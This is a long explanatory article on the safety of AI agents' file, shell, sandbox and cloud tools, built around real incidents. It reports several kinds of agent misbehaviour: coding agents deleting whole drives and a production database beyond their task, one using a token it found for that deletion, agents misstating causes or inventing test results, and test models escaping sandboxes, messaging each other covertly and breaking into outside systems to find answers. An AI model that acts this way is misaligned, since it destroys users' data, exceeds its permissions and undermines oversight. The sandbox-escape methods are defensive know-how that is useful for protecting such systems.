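Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, was involved in a larger loss that November. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer, was building a small program to rate and sort his pictures. The program's server needed a restart, and the agent set out to clear the project's cache first. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on drive D: without asking for confirmation. In later messages, the agent said it had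 mistakenly targeted the drive instead of the project folder, but it is unclear why the path ended up as the whole drive.

Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without waiting for approval. The Register, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that he accepted part of the blame and assigned the rest to a product with no guardrails against an obviously dangerous command. He ran Recuva, a file recovery program, but Fudzilla reports that it recovered none of his images, videos or other media. Agents can also be wrong about the causes of their own accidents. This one attributed the permanent loss to the `/q` option, but `/q` only suppresses the confirmation prompt, and `rmdir` bypasses the Recycle Bin with or without it.

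Tassos posted his exchange with the agent and an 11-minute video. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating, but did not confirm the cause in that statement.

The most recent case is also the most instructive about file paths. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had asked for eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data and told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The last required a fresh test copy, called a mirror, so the agent had to delete the old one.

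The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders on the same computer, in this case folders in the live project. The agent wrote a Python script for the deletion, and according to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links. But a junction is not a symbolic link, and Python's usual test for symbolic links returns "false" for one. The script followed the junctions and deleted the contents of the folders they pointed to, for a total of 55,550 files.

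The script started in the right folder, so a check of that folder's path alone would have passed. A safe recursive deletion has to check every item and remove a link or junction without entering it. Python's standard function for deleting a folder tree has done this for junctions since version 3.8, so calling it would probably have been safer than the agent's custom script.

The deletion also damaged the project's local Git repository, which stored earlier versions of its files. An index listing 7,221 paths survived, but the contents and history were gone. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports that much of the Reddit discussion was about the lack of a remote copy. Commenters suggested recovery software and Windows shadow copies, but it isn't known whether either worked.

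The press reports agree closely, but they all retell one person's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. The technical explanation is plausible and the numbers are consistent, but Anthropic had not publicly confirmed the case by early October.

Similar reports keep appearing. *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), an unconfirmed post on Google's developer forum, describes Antigravity erasing a laptop's whole C: drive in July 2026.

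### Undoing an agent's changes

A good backup would have reduced most of these losses to a nuisance. Of the reported incidents where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. Where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and produced false statements, such as invented test results, in another 11%.

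Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, citing Claude Code's documentation, reports that the product's built-in undo can reverse changes made with its own editing tools, but not deletions, moves or copies made by shell commands. It therefore would not have restored files deleted by a script.

Git is better for recovering lost files, but it was built to track source code and saves only the versions that someone has committed. It doesn't cover files outside the repository, and developers usually exclude large data files and files with passwords. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder named `.git`, which an agent can delete along with the other files. Pushing commits to a remote server protects against this, unless the agent also has permission to rewrite the remote history.

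Filesystem snapshots, which ZFS and Btrfs support, can keep earlier versions of a whole directory tree whether or not Git tracks it. The data has to be on a filesystem that supports snapshots, and somebody has to choose the directories in advance. Rolling back also discards any changes the user or another program has made in the same directories since the snapshot. Restoring single files avoids this, but somebody first has to work out which files the agent changed.

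Zhong and colleagues propose a filesystem designed for agents, called YoloFS after "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent run without approvals. It sits between the agent and the computer's normal filesystem:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts any new, changed, renamed or deleted files in a staging area. The agent sees the changes as if they had happened, but the real files stay as they were.
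2. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of what changed.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version, so the user can still inspect it.
4. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither.

Undoing an agent's changes doesn't protect a secret it has already read, so YoloFS also has rules for each path. A rule can allow access, make the path read-only, block it, or ask the user before any access or only before a write. The process waits while the user decides, and YoloFS refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time. The rules cover shell commands as well as file tools because they apply to the file itself, not to the wording of a command.

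YoloFS keeps the contents of changed files in one flat store. It also keeps a map in memory from each path to its current contents, and a journal of changes to that map. Snapshots add little overhead because each one is only a marker in the journal. To go back to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the relevant part of the journal to rebuild the map. Renaming a huge file changes one entry in the map and copies nothing.

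To test whether agents would use YoloFS to correct themselves, the researchers wrote 11 small tasks, each built around an ordinary command with a hidden destructive effect. For example, a "formatter" deleted documentation, and a "lint" command, which should only check code for errors, deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose code the agent couldn't see. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, failed ten of the tasks without YoloFS. With YoloFS, and with no extra prompt to look for damage, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

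In the other three, the agent accepted the changes as normal. One was a deployment script that copied the source folder to its destination and then deleted the original. The changes were only staged, so the real files were still safe in all three cases, but they would stay safe only if the user read the list of changed files and objected. People who approve commands without reading them may well do the same with this list, particularly if it is long.

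A second test used 112 routine operations, such as copying or deleting one file, some of them outside the project or through a symbolic link. Claude Code completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS cut the number of times it had to ask the user from 0.9 per task to 0.4. Codex completed 100% and also asked 0.4 times per task, by running commands in a sandbox and asking only when one had to run outside it. Whether YoloFS is more convenient therefore depends on the product it is compared with, and its undo feature is a stronger argument for it.

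YoloFS read and wrote a large file at a speed within 2% of that of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only extra time was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. OverlayFS, an existing Linux system that also keeps changes in a separate layer, was 18% slower than YoloFS in that test, and in another test it couldn't go beyond about 50 snapshots.

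Eleven projects of at most 41 lines of code each are weak evidence of how agents would behave in a large project. Newer models might notice more of the damage, or give more convincing reasons to dismiss it. Another practical obstacle is that YoloFS runs only on Linux, and all three deletions described above happened on Windows.

| Method | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in undo | Changes made with its own editing tools | Files that shell commands delete, move or copy |
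| Local Git repository | Committed versions of tracked files | Uncommitted work, excluded files, anything outside the repository, and everything if `.git` is lost |
| Remote Git repository | Whatever someone has pushed | The same files as local Git, and any commits not yet pushed |
| ZFS or Btrfs snapshots | Everything in the chosen directories at that moment | Other directories and later work; can't separate the agent's changes from the user's |
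| YoloFS | Every file change in the agent's session, command by command, until the user commits | Changes the user has committed, secrets already read, and effects on databases or online services |
| Separate backup | Whatever it copied, even after the whole disk is lost | Changes since the last copy |

By default, YoloFS lets an agent read files inside the project without asking, so a password file there needs its own rule. For a Windows user, the most useful protection available today is probably an automatic backup to a place the agent's account can't change. A plugged-in external drive doesn't protect the backup if the agent can write to it, and a synced cloud folder may delete the cloud copy of a file within seconds of the agent deleting the original.

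## Shell and code tools

A shell tool runs a command as if someone had typed it into a terminal. A code interpreter runs a program, usually one written in Python. Each is a single short entry in an inventory of tools, but a shell can do the work of most of the others because a command can start any program that the account has permission to run.

| If the agent has no tool for | A shell can use | What still limits it |
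|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | `cat`, `grep`, `find` | The account's file permissions |
| Changing or deleting files | `mv`, `rm`, or a short script | The account's file permissions |
| Managing cloud services | `aws`, `gcloud` or `az`, if the machine has them | The permissions of the saved login |
| Publishing code | `git push` | The permissions of the saved key or token |
| Sending data to a server | `curl`, `scp` | Network rules |
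| Running something later | `cron`, or a terminal's start-up file | The account's permissions |
| Anything that needs a missing program | `pip install`, `npm install` | Network rules, and having a folder it can write to |

Programs such as `aws` and `git` find the user's saved login on their own, so a model that runs them acts with that login's permissions without needing to know any passwords.

Removing an agent's delete tool changes little if the agent still has a shell, because shell commands can also delete files. For the same reason, an agent with only `read` and `shell` tools is not read-only. Removing the shell but leaving a Python interpreter on the same machine doesn't help much either, because Python can delete files, open network connections and start other programs. Dedicated tools are still worth having, since a model with a good editing tool will probably use it for most edits,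 and a log of `edit` calls is much easier to review than a log of shell scripts. But they don't limit what the agent can do, which depends on the permissions of the account that runs the shell and on the network it can reach.

A shell also tends to have far more access than the task needs. In an example from OpenAI's guide to its shell tool, a model on a Mac has to find the largest PDF in the Documents folder. The model needs only the names and sizes of the files in that folder, but a shell in the user's own session can also open everything else in the account.

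The sample code in OpenAI's *Local shell*, the guide to an older version of its shell tool, passes all of the developer's environment variables to every command. These variables often contain API keys. OpenAI's library reads its key from one by default, so a command that prints the environment would put that key into the model's context. OpenAI warns that the sample omits security checks. Passing only the variables a command needs would fix this leak, but keys stored in files would still be exposed.

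### Where the shell runs

A shell can run in the user's own session, with the same access to files as the user. It can also run as a restricted process, an ordinary program on the same machine for which the operating system limits the files and network addresses it can use. A container gives the shell its own set of files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. Developers can run containers on their own machines or rent them from a supplier.

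| Where the shell runs | Files | Network | Logins | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own session | Everything the user can open | Everything the user's computer can reach, including office systems | The user's saved logins and environment variables | Every change |
| Restricted process | Whatever the rules permit, often only the project for writes | Off, limited or open, depending on the rules | Any in files it can read, and any the developer passes in | Changes in the permitted folders |
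| Local container | Its own files and any folders the developer shares with it | Usually open unless the developer closes it | Any the developer passes in or shares | Changes to shared folders; the rest lasts until someone deletes the container |
| Hosted container | Its own files and any the developer uploads | The supplier's setting; off by default at OpenAI | Any the developer supplies | Files until the container expires, and any effects on other services |

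A tool can be called sandboxed with only some of these limits on. For example, the OpenAI Agents SDK documentation shows the `codex` tool, which starts a separate coding agent, with its sandbox set to "workspace-write", network access on and the approval policy set to "never". These settings stop the agent from overwriting files outside the workspace, but it could still send anything it can read to an outside server without approval.

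The security of local containers also depends on how the developer sets them up. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model with a shell tries to read a protected file outside its container. Across 18 scenarios, leading models got out through well-known configuration mistakes, such as a writable folder shared from the host or a container with excessive privileges. They didn't solve the scenarios that required attacking the kernel. Stronger models have appeared since these March 2026 results, which are therefore better evidence that badly configured containers fail than that well-configured ones hold. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually a stronger barrier.

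Running an agent's commands in a hosted container can mean giving up human approval of them. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets developers require a person's approval for commands in a local shell, but under its documentation, developers should not set the approval options for a hosted one. Hosted commands therefore run unchecked, but in an isolated container instead of on a real machine. For most tasks, isolation is probably the better choice, because few people can reliably spot the dangerous line in a long script.

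The sample code for local approvals in OpenAI's shell guide turns approval on but supplies a function that approves every request. The sample is harmless as printed because its shell is a placeholder that runs nothing. If a developer replaced the placeholder with a working shell but kept the function, the approval step would never stop a command.

### OpenAI's hosted shell

OpenAI's hosted shell runs on OpenAI's servers in a container currently based on Debian 12, a version of Linux. Commands run without `sudo`, the usual way to get administrator rights on Linux, and the container has no outbound network access by default. With the network off, a model that follows an injected instruction can still ruin the files in the container, but it can't use the shell to send them anywhere. It could still leak them through another tool, such as email.

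Opening the network takes two steps. An administrator first sets a list of permitted domains for the whole organisation, and the developer then names the domains for a particular request. The request can narrow the organisation's list but can't add to it, and OpenAI rejects any request that tries. A tool entry with one permitted domain looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "shell",
  "environment": {
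    "type": "container_auto",
    "network_policy": {
      "type": "allowlist",
      "allowed_domains": ["api.example.com"],
      "domain_secrets": [
        { "domain": "api.example.com", "name": "API_KEY", "value": "(the real key)" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The `domain_secrets` field lets the agent use a key without seeing it. The model and the container have only the placeholder `$API_KEY`. A program outside the container replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes to the approved domain. If an injected instruction led the model to send the key to another server, that server would receive only the placeholder.

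This protects the key from theft but not from misuse. If the key permits deletion at `api.example.com`, the agent can delete things there. The approved service could also return the key in its reply. One of OpenAI's examples sends a dummy key to a test page that repeats the headers it receives, so the model would see the key unless OpenAI also masks replies. OpenAI's Java version of the example discards the reply and tells the model never to print secret values.

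A developer can reuse a hosted container across requests, and its files and skills stay available while it is active. OpenAI's example sets the container to expire after 20 minutes without activity. OpenAI deletes the data when the container expires or the developer deletes it. If a malicious document leads the model to plant a script during one task, the script may still be there for the next task in the same container. Starting a new container for each task, or at least for each customer, prevents this.

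### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox is useful only if the agent can move data in and results out, and each route is an exception to the sandbox's isolation.

Shared folders are the most obvious exception. A container that mounts a project folder with write access gives the agent the user's actual files, so `rm` inside the container deletes them. Some products share more than the user realises. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent, ran its work in a virtual machine on the user's Mac but gave that machine write access to the Mac's whole file system. Only the restrictions on the agent's ordinary account kept it from those files. Researchers at the security company Accomplish AI used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to bypass those restrictions and reach files far outside the folder they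 had connected. Anthropic closed their report without issuing a fix. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default, but people who run it locally are still exposed.

An attack can also get out through a folder when the sandbox works as intended. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers Pillar Security's research on programs outside the sandbox that read a coding agent's output. Build scripts and editor settings are as risky in this case as they are without a sandbox.

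Tokens that the developer passes in are another exception. Code running in a container with a cloud administrator's token and permission to contact the cloud provider can delete the company's databases without touching any files on the host.

Permitted domains are harder to judge because a domain can be used for more than the developer intended. OpenAI advises developers to permit only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data, yet its example for installing Python packages permits github.com, where anyone can open an account and receive files. Fetching packages through an internal copy of the package registry would avoid the need to permit github.com, but the agent can then attack that copy. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that an agent that can take over any permitted service gains whatever access that service has.

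The filter itself can also be faulty. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security start-up AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a hosted product, that could let an agent bypass its list of permitted domains and send data out.

A few harmless commands, run from inside a Linux sandbox, show much of what it leaves open:

```sh
id                              # the account the shell runs under
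mount                           # file systems, including shared folders
env | cut -d= -f1               # names of environment variables, not values
curl -m 5 https://example.com   # should fail if the network is off
```

The last command should also fail if the sandbox allows connections only to other domains. If it succeeds, the network is open, even if the settings page shows otherwise. A failure shows only that this one direct connection didn't work.

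### Why lists of forbidden commands fail

Developers who can't isolate a shell often try to filter its commands. The easiest filter to write is a blocklist, which rejects any command that matches a forbidden pattern. But a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. A rule against `rm` doesn't stop `find -delete`, `git clean`, or a two-line Python script that removes a folder. The developer has to anticipate every method, because one omission is enough for someone to get past the list.

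The shell tool in MS-Agent, an open-source agent framework from ModelScope, used a method called `check_safe()` to compare each command with a list of forbidden patterns before running it. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes the flaw in this check, CVE-2026-2256. An attacker could encode a command or use different shell syntax so that it matched none of the patterns. The command could reach the agent in a document that a user had asked it to summarise.

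The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle newly found flaws, contacted ModelScope about the MS-Agent flaw in January 2026. It had received neither a patch nor a statement when it published its note on 2 March. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to and including 1.6.0rc1 as affected and rates the severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. Itamar Yochpaz, who found the flaw, says it could lead to full compromise of the host. The damage depends largely on the account MS-Agent runs under, because the attacker's commands run with the same permissions.

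CVE-2026-26030, the Semantic Kernel flaw behind the hotel finder, shows the same weakness in a tool that wasn't supposed to run commands at all. Semantic Kernel pasted the city into a small Python function written as text and passed the text to `eval`, which runs text as code. The difference between that design and a safe one is small:

```python
# Unsafe: the city becomes part of a program
matches = eval(f"lambda hotel: hotel.city == '{city}'")

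# Safe: the city stays a piece of data
matches = lambda hotel: hotel.city == city
```

The first version lets whoever controls the city name write part of the program, while in the second, a strange city name will at worst match no hotel.

Besides its incomplete list of dangerous names, the framework had two protections. It accepted the text only if it was a single small function, and it ran the text with Python's built-in functions removed. Microsoft's researchers got past both. Their text had the form of a single function, so it passed the first check. Removing the built-in functions didn't stop them, because in Python even a simple value is linked to the rest of the language, and code can follow those links to functions that start programs.

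The fix mostly replaces the blocklist with allowlists, which accept only what the developer names. The filter may now contain only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, simple logic and arithmetic, and may call only functions that Microsoft has judged safe. The only bare name it may use is its own parameter, `hotel` in the example above. A blocklist of dangerous attributes remains as an extra layer. An attacker now has to do harm using only what is permitted, which is much harder than finding one dangerous item the developers forgot to block.

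The flaw affects only agents that use the filter in the In-Memory Vector Store, a component that keeps searchable data in memory. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) recommends that anyone who can't upgrade avoid using the component in production. Upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone has already exploited the flaw. Microsoft advises checking the host's records from the whole period when the old version was running, especially for unexpected programs that the agent's process started. If there are any, the company running the agent should also replace every credential the agent could reach.

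An allowlist of shell commands needs more thought than an allowlist of expressions, because many ordinary programs can start other programs. Allowing `python` allows nearly everything, and `find` can delete files and run commands. The check also has to cover the whole command. The Python sample in OpenAI's current guide passes the command to a shell as a single string, in which a semicolon can start another command. A check on only the first word would accept `ls` and miss whatever follows the semicolon.

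Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Agent Vulnerability Raises New Security Questions for Autonomous Tool Frameworks* quotes two security executives who would avoid the problem altogether. Yagub Rahimov of Polygraf AI would ask first whether the agent needs a shell. Ken Johnson of DryRun Security would give the model a set of predefined actions with strict arguments. Both men run companies that sell security products, but the advice is sound and costs little to follow. If an agent uses its shell only to run two sets of tests, a developer could replace the shell with this:

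```python
import subprocess

SUITES = {
    "unit": ["pytest", "tests/unit"],
    "web":  ["pytest", "tests/web"],
}

def run_tests(suite):
    return subprocess.run(SUITES[suite], capture_output=True,
                          text=True, timeout=300)
```

The model can only choose "unit" or "web", and any other value causes an error. No shell interprets the command, so a semicolon has no special meaning. However, if the agent can also edit the test files, it can put any code in a test and run it, so the function has to run in a sandbox.

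Predefined actions suit agents that do a known job. A general coding agent has to run commands that nobody could list in advance, so the account it runs under and the sandbox have to provide most of the protection. A blocklist can still catch some accidental commands, such as one that would delete a whole drive, but it shouldn't be relied on to make a shell safe.

### AutoJack: code execution through a neighbouring program

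An agent without a shell may still be able to reach a program that runs commands. In June 2026, Microsoft described such an attack, named AutoJack, on AutoGen Studio, a prototyping tool for building agents with the Microsoft Research framework AutoGen. AutoGen Studio runs as a web service on the developer's machine, and in the affected builds it could start MCP servers, which means it could start programs.

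The service accepted MCP connections only from web pages on the same machine. This is a reasonable defence when a person is browsing, because a page from an outside site is identified as such and the service refuses it. But Microsoft found that a page loaded in an agent's browser, which runs on the developer's machine, could get past the check.

Two other mistakes made the connection dangerous. The service's login check skipped the MCP addresses on the assumption that the MCP code would do its own check. The MCP code never did, so turning on a login didn't protect those addresses. The service also took the name of the program to start from the connection's web address, without checking that the program was an MCP server.

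Microsoft tested the whole chain with an agent that summarised web pages. The researchers gave the agent the address of a page they had prepared. When the agent's browser opened the page, a script in it connected to AutoGen Studio, which then started the Windows calculator under the developer's account. A harmful program could have been started the same way. The attack only required the agent to open the page, as it would for any summary, and worked without the model requesting a command or following any text on the page.

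According to Microsoft, the vulnerable code was never in a release on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The flaw affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main branch of its source code after the MCP feature was added and before the fix, commit b047730. Microsoft downloaded the current release, 0.4.2.2, and confirmed that it doesn't contain the MCP component. The Hacker News (2026) agrees about that release but found the vulnerable code in two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. An ordinary installation skips pre-releases, so probably few people installed them. In the fixed code, the service stores the program's details itself instead of reading them from the address, and the MCP addresses go through the normal login check.

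This arrangement is common well beyond AutoGen Studio. Developers' machines often run databases, debugging tools and MCP servers that require no password because only local programs can connect to them. An agent with a browser or a shell is a local program, so it can connect to them too. An inventory of the agent's tools won't list these services, so a reviewer has to check the machine as well. On Linux, `ss -ltn` lists the ports accepting connections. Microsoft recommends requiring a login even for local services and running the browsing agent under a different user account, in a container or in a virtual machine. A different user account alone doesn't block connections to local services, so it helps only if the services also check who is connecting.

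### Test environments that were not isolated

AI companies test their models' hacking skills in sandboxes, often with the usual safeguards switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. These agents were far more skilled and persistent than an AI office assistant, and their task was hacking. The cases still matter to anyone who relies on a sandbox, because both companies believed theirs were closed.

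OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but models could install software through an internal package service that fetched packages from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and made it send requests on their behalf. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left one another messages there. The agents then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for answers to test problems they couldn't solve.

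OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. An internal team noticed unintended internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how much that access mattered. OpenAI rebuilt the package service, but by 8 July agents were using it to reach the internet again. An alert on 19 July led investigators to discover what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several warnings.

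In a later test, OpenAI also measured how much the missing safeguards mattered. Models attacked the infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. However, this result comes from the company's own test, and making attacks rarer doesn't remove the weaknesses they would exploit.

Models escaped Anthropic's test environments without such ingenuity. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In six runs, models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied them. The models mostly mistook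 real companies' systems for part of the exercise and broke in by basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' goals. The prompt falsely said that the models had no internet access, which supports that view, but in four of the runs an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that a target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it realised the same thing. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison. The prompt was irrelevant to containment, because telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it.

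Anthropic would probably have found its mistake before the tests began if it had tried to open an outside web page from inside the environment. The same check would not have revealed the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox, where direct connections failed but agents could get out through a service they had permission to use. OpenAI now says its network controls should hold even if an agent takes over such a service, and it is continuously using its models to attack its own sandboxes to test this.

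Many companies have a smaller version of OpenAI's arrangement, because their build servers and coding agents often install packages through an internal package service. If that service could connect only to the few registries it fetches from, an agent that took it over could reach far fewer systems. The service should also hold no credentials for other internal systems, and someone should get an alert when it contacts a new address.

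## Cloud and database tools

A company that rents servers from a cloud provider can create, resize or delete them by sending the provider a short request. An agent can send the same requests through a dedicated cloud tool or from a shell. Some of these requests destroy far more than deleting files would.

If a bookings database runs on a rented server, an agent with a database login can read or change its records with SQL, the usual language for database queries. An agent with a cloud login or token can use the provider's management interface to change the server, the disk that stores the records, and often the backups.

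| Request | Who carries it out | What disappears | Usual way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE id = 7` | The database | One booking | Copy it from a backup, or enter it again |
| `DELETE FROM bookings` | The database | Every booking | Restore the database to a moment before the deletion |
| `DROP TABLE bookings` | The database | Every booking and the table itself | The same |
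| Delete the server or its disk | The provider | Every table, the database's own logs and sometimes its backups | A copy stored elsewhere, or help from the provider |

SQL commands can empty a database, but the server usually keeps running and its backups survive. A management request to the cloud provider can delete the server and backups too. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post from the database-software company Prisma, cites an agent that deleted a database on RDS, Amazon's managed database service, along with its snapshots.

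A read-only database account stops an agent from changing records through SQL, but this restriction doesn't apply to cloud tools, which use a different login. If the agent also has a cloud token that can delete servers, it can still destroy every record without running a query.

### General tools and single-purpose tools

Strands' older cloud tool, `use_aws`, takes the name of an AWS service and the name of an operation. In an example from Strands Agents, the service is `s3` and the operation is `list_buckets`, so the call lists the account's storage buckets and changes nothing. With other values, the same tool could delete a database:

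```python
agent.tool.use_aws(service_name="rds", operation_name="delete_db_instance",
                   parameters={"DBInstanceIdentifier": "bookings",
                               "SkipFinalSnapshot": True},
                   region="us-west-2")
```

When `SkipFinalSnapshot` is set, AWS deletes the database without saving a final copy. AWS also deletes the database's automatic backups by default, but it keeps manual snapshots.

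The tool's schema does not distinguish between the two calls. Whether AWS carries out the deletion depends on the permissions of the account or role the tool uses. AWS would reject the request from a role that can only list and describe resources, but accept it from an administrator.

The AWS MCP Server, which Strands now recommends instead, is just as general. According to AWS's *Understanding MCP server tools*, the server's `aws___call_aws` tool can call most of AWS's more than 15,000 operations. Another tool, `aws___run_script`, runs Python code with access to those operations, so one tool call could delete every database the role can delete. A third, `aws___get_presigned_url`, creates links for uploading or downloading stored files. Anyone with a link can use it until it expires, so an agent could leak a private file by putting its link in a message.

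AWS rejects requests to delete a database while its deletion protection setting is on. But an agent whose role can also modify the database can turn the setting off and try again, and it might well do so if it treats the rejection as another error to fix.

A tool written for one operation looks like this:

```python
import boto3

rds = boto3.client("rds", region_name="us-west-2")

def bookings_database_status():
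    reply = rds.describe_db_instances(DBInstanceIdentifier="bookings")
    return reply["DBInstances"][0]["DBInstanceStatus"]
```

The model supplies no values to this call, so neither a mistake nor an injected instruction can turn it into a deletion. A shell with the same AWS login would bypass this limit, so the role the function uses should permit only the one operation it needs.

An agent that does general infrastructure management needs too many operations for tools like this, so most of the limits on what it can do have to come from its role.

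### The PocketOS deletion

An agent doesn't need a cloud tool to delete cloud infrastructure. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the loss a day later. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, gave its own account in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

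1. The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage attached to a service. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a way to log in to Railway and found an API token in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
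4. It used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to send Railway one request. The request contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID.
5. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database, and the backups linked to it disappeared from PocketOS's view as well.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. A person deleting the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the API had no such delay and required no confirmation.

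Someone reviewing the agent's tools would have found a shell but perhaps no mention of Railway. Crane had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's instructions told it not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked. These rules and instructions could not block a request that Railway would accept.

#### What the token could do

Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of its services), and that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. In his view, every Railway token effectively gave administrator access. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that narrower tokens existed but this one had account scope, the widest available. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the job required.

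Railway's documentation supports part of each account. According to *Public API*, an account token can do anything its owner can do, across all of the owner's workspaces, while a workspace token covers one workspace. A project token covers one environment in one project, so Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by environment. But none of these types restricts what a token can do where it works, and the documentation lists no token just for domain settings. In the forum thread *API token read only access*, started by mariocodesforfun, one reply says that tokens should inherit the access of the user who creates them, so a token from a team member with few permissions might have been safer. Another customer in the thread asks for a read-only token to use with AI agents.

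Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) gives a different version, in which the agent received the key for an infrastructure task and misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions such an instruction, and both say the agent found the token itself. Their accounts are better evidence because they come from the two companies involved and agree on this point, even though the companies dispute who was to blame.

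#### What PocketOS recovered

Reports also differ on whether PocketOS permanently lost its data, mainly because they date from different days. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent Saturday helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

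Railway recovered the data on Sunday, after PocketOS had been without its recent records for about two days. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes Crane as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, found out. Cooper also says it took 30 minutes, counting from when he and Crane connected.

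It is less clear which copy Railway used. Crane wrote that the backups were stored in the volume and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable" on Railway's website, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups for every customer at another site. He doesn't say which backups held the recovered data.

Customers shouldn't count on that kind of rescue. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had reported in *Postgress volume lost* deleting the wrong production volume with the same `volumeDelete` request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention any disaster backup. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, so deletion without a delay was also a risk for people making the request themselves.

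#### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose that everything happened as it did on 24 April, except for one condition:

| The one change | What the request would probably have done | What PocketOS would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| A project token for staging | Failed, if Railway treated the volume as part of production | Nothing, or at most test data |
| A project token for production | Deleted the volume | The same data as in April |
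| A token that could only change domains | Failed | Nothing |
| A 48-hour soft delete | Taken the database offline | No stored data if someone restored it in time, but any bookings customers couldn't make meanwhile |
| A daily backup with another company | Deleted the volume | Up to a day of records, and the time needed to restore the rest |

A narrower token helps only if its limits rule out the harmful action. PocketOS used the token to manage its services' domains, and most of those services were presumably in production. A careful developer could have chosen a project token for production, the narrowest type that did the job, and the agent could still have deleted the database with it. It is also unclear whether a staging token would have prevented the deletion, because neither account explains how a task in staging led the agent to a production volume's ID. If one volume ID covered both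 environments, the outcome would depend on how Railway checked the request.

PocketOS already had a backup outside the volume, but it was three months old. A daily copy would have reduced the gap to a day. The copy would need a separate login that the agent couldn't find, because a token that opens every project in an account also gives access to any backup stored there.

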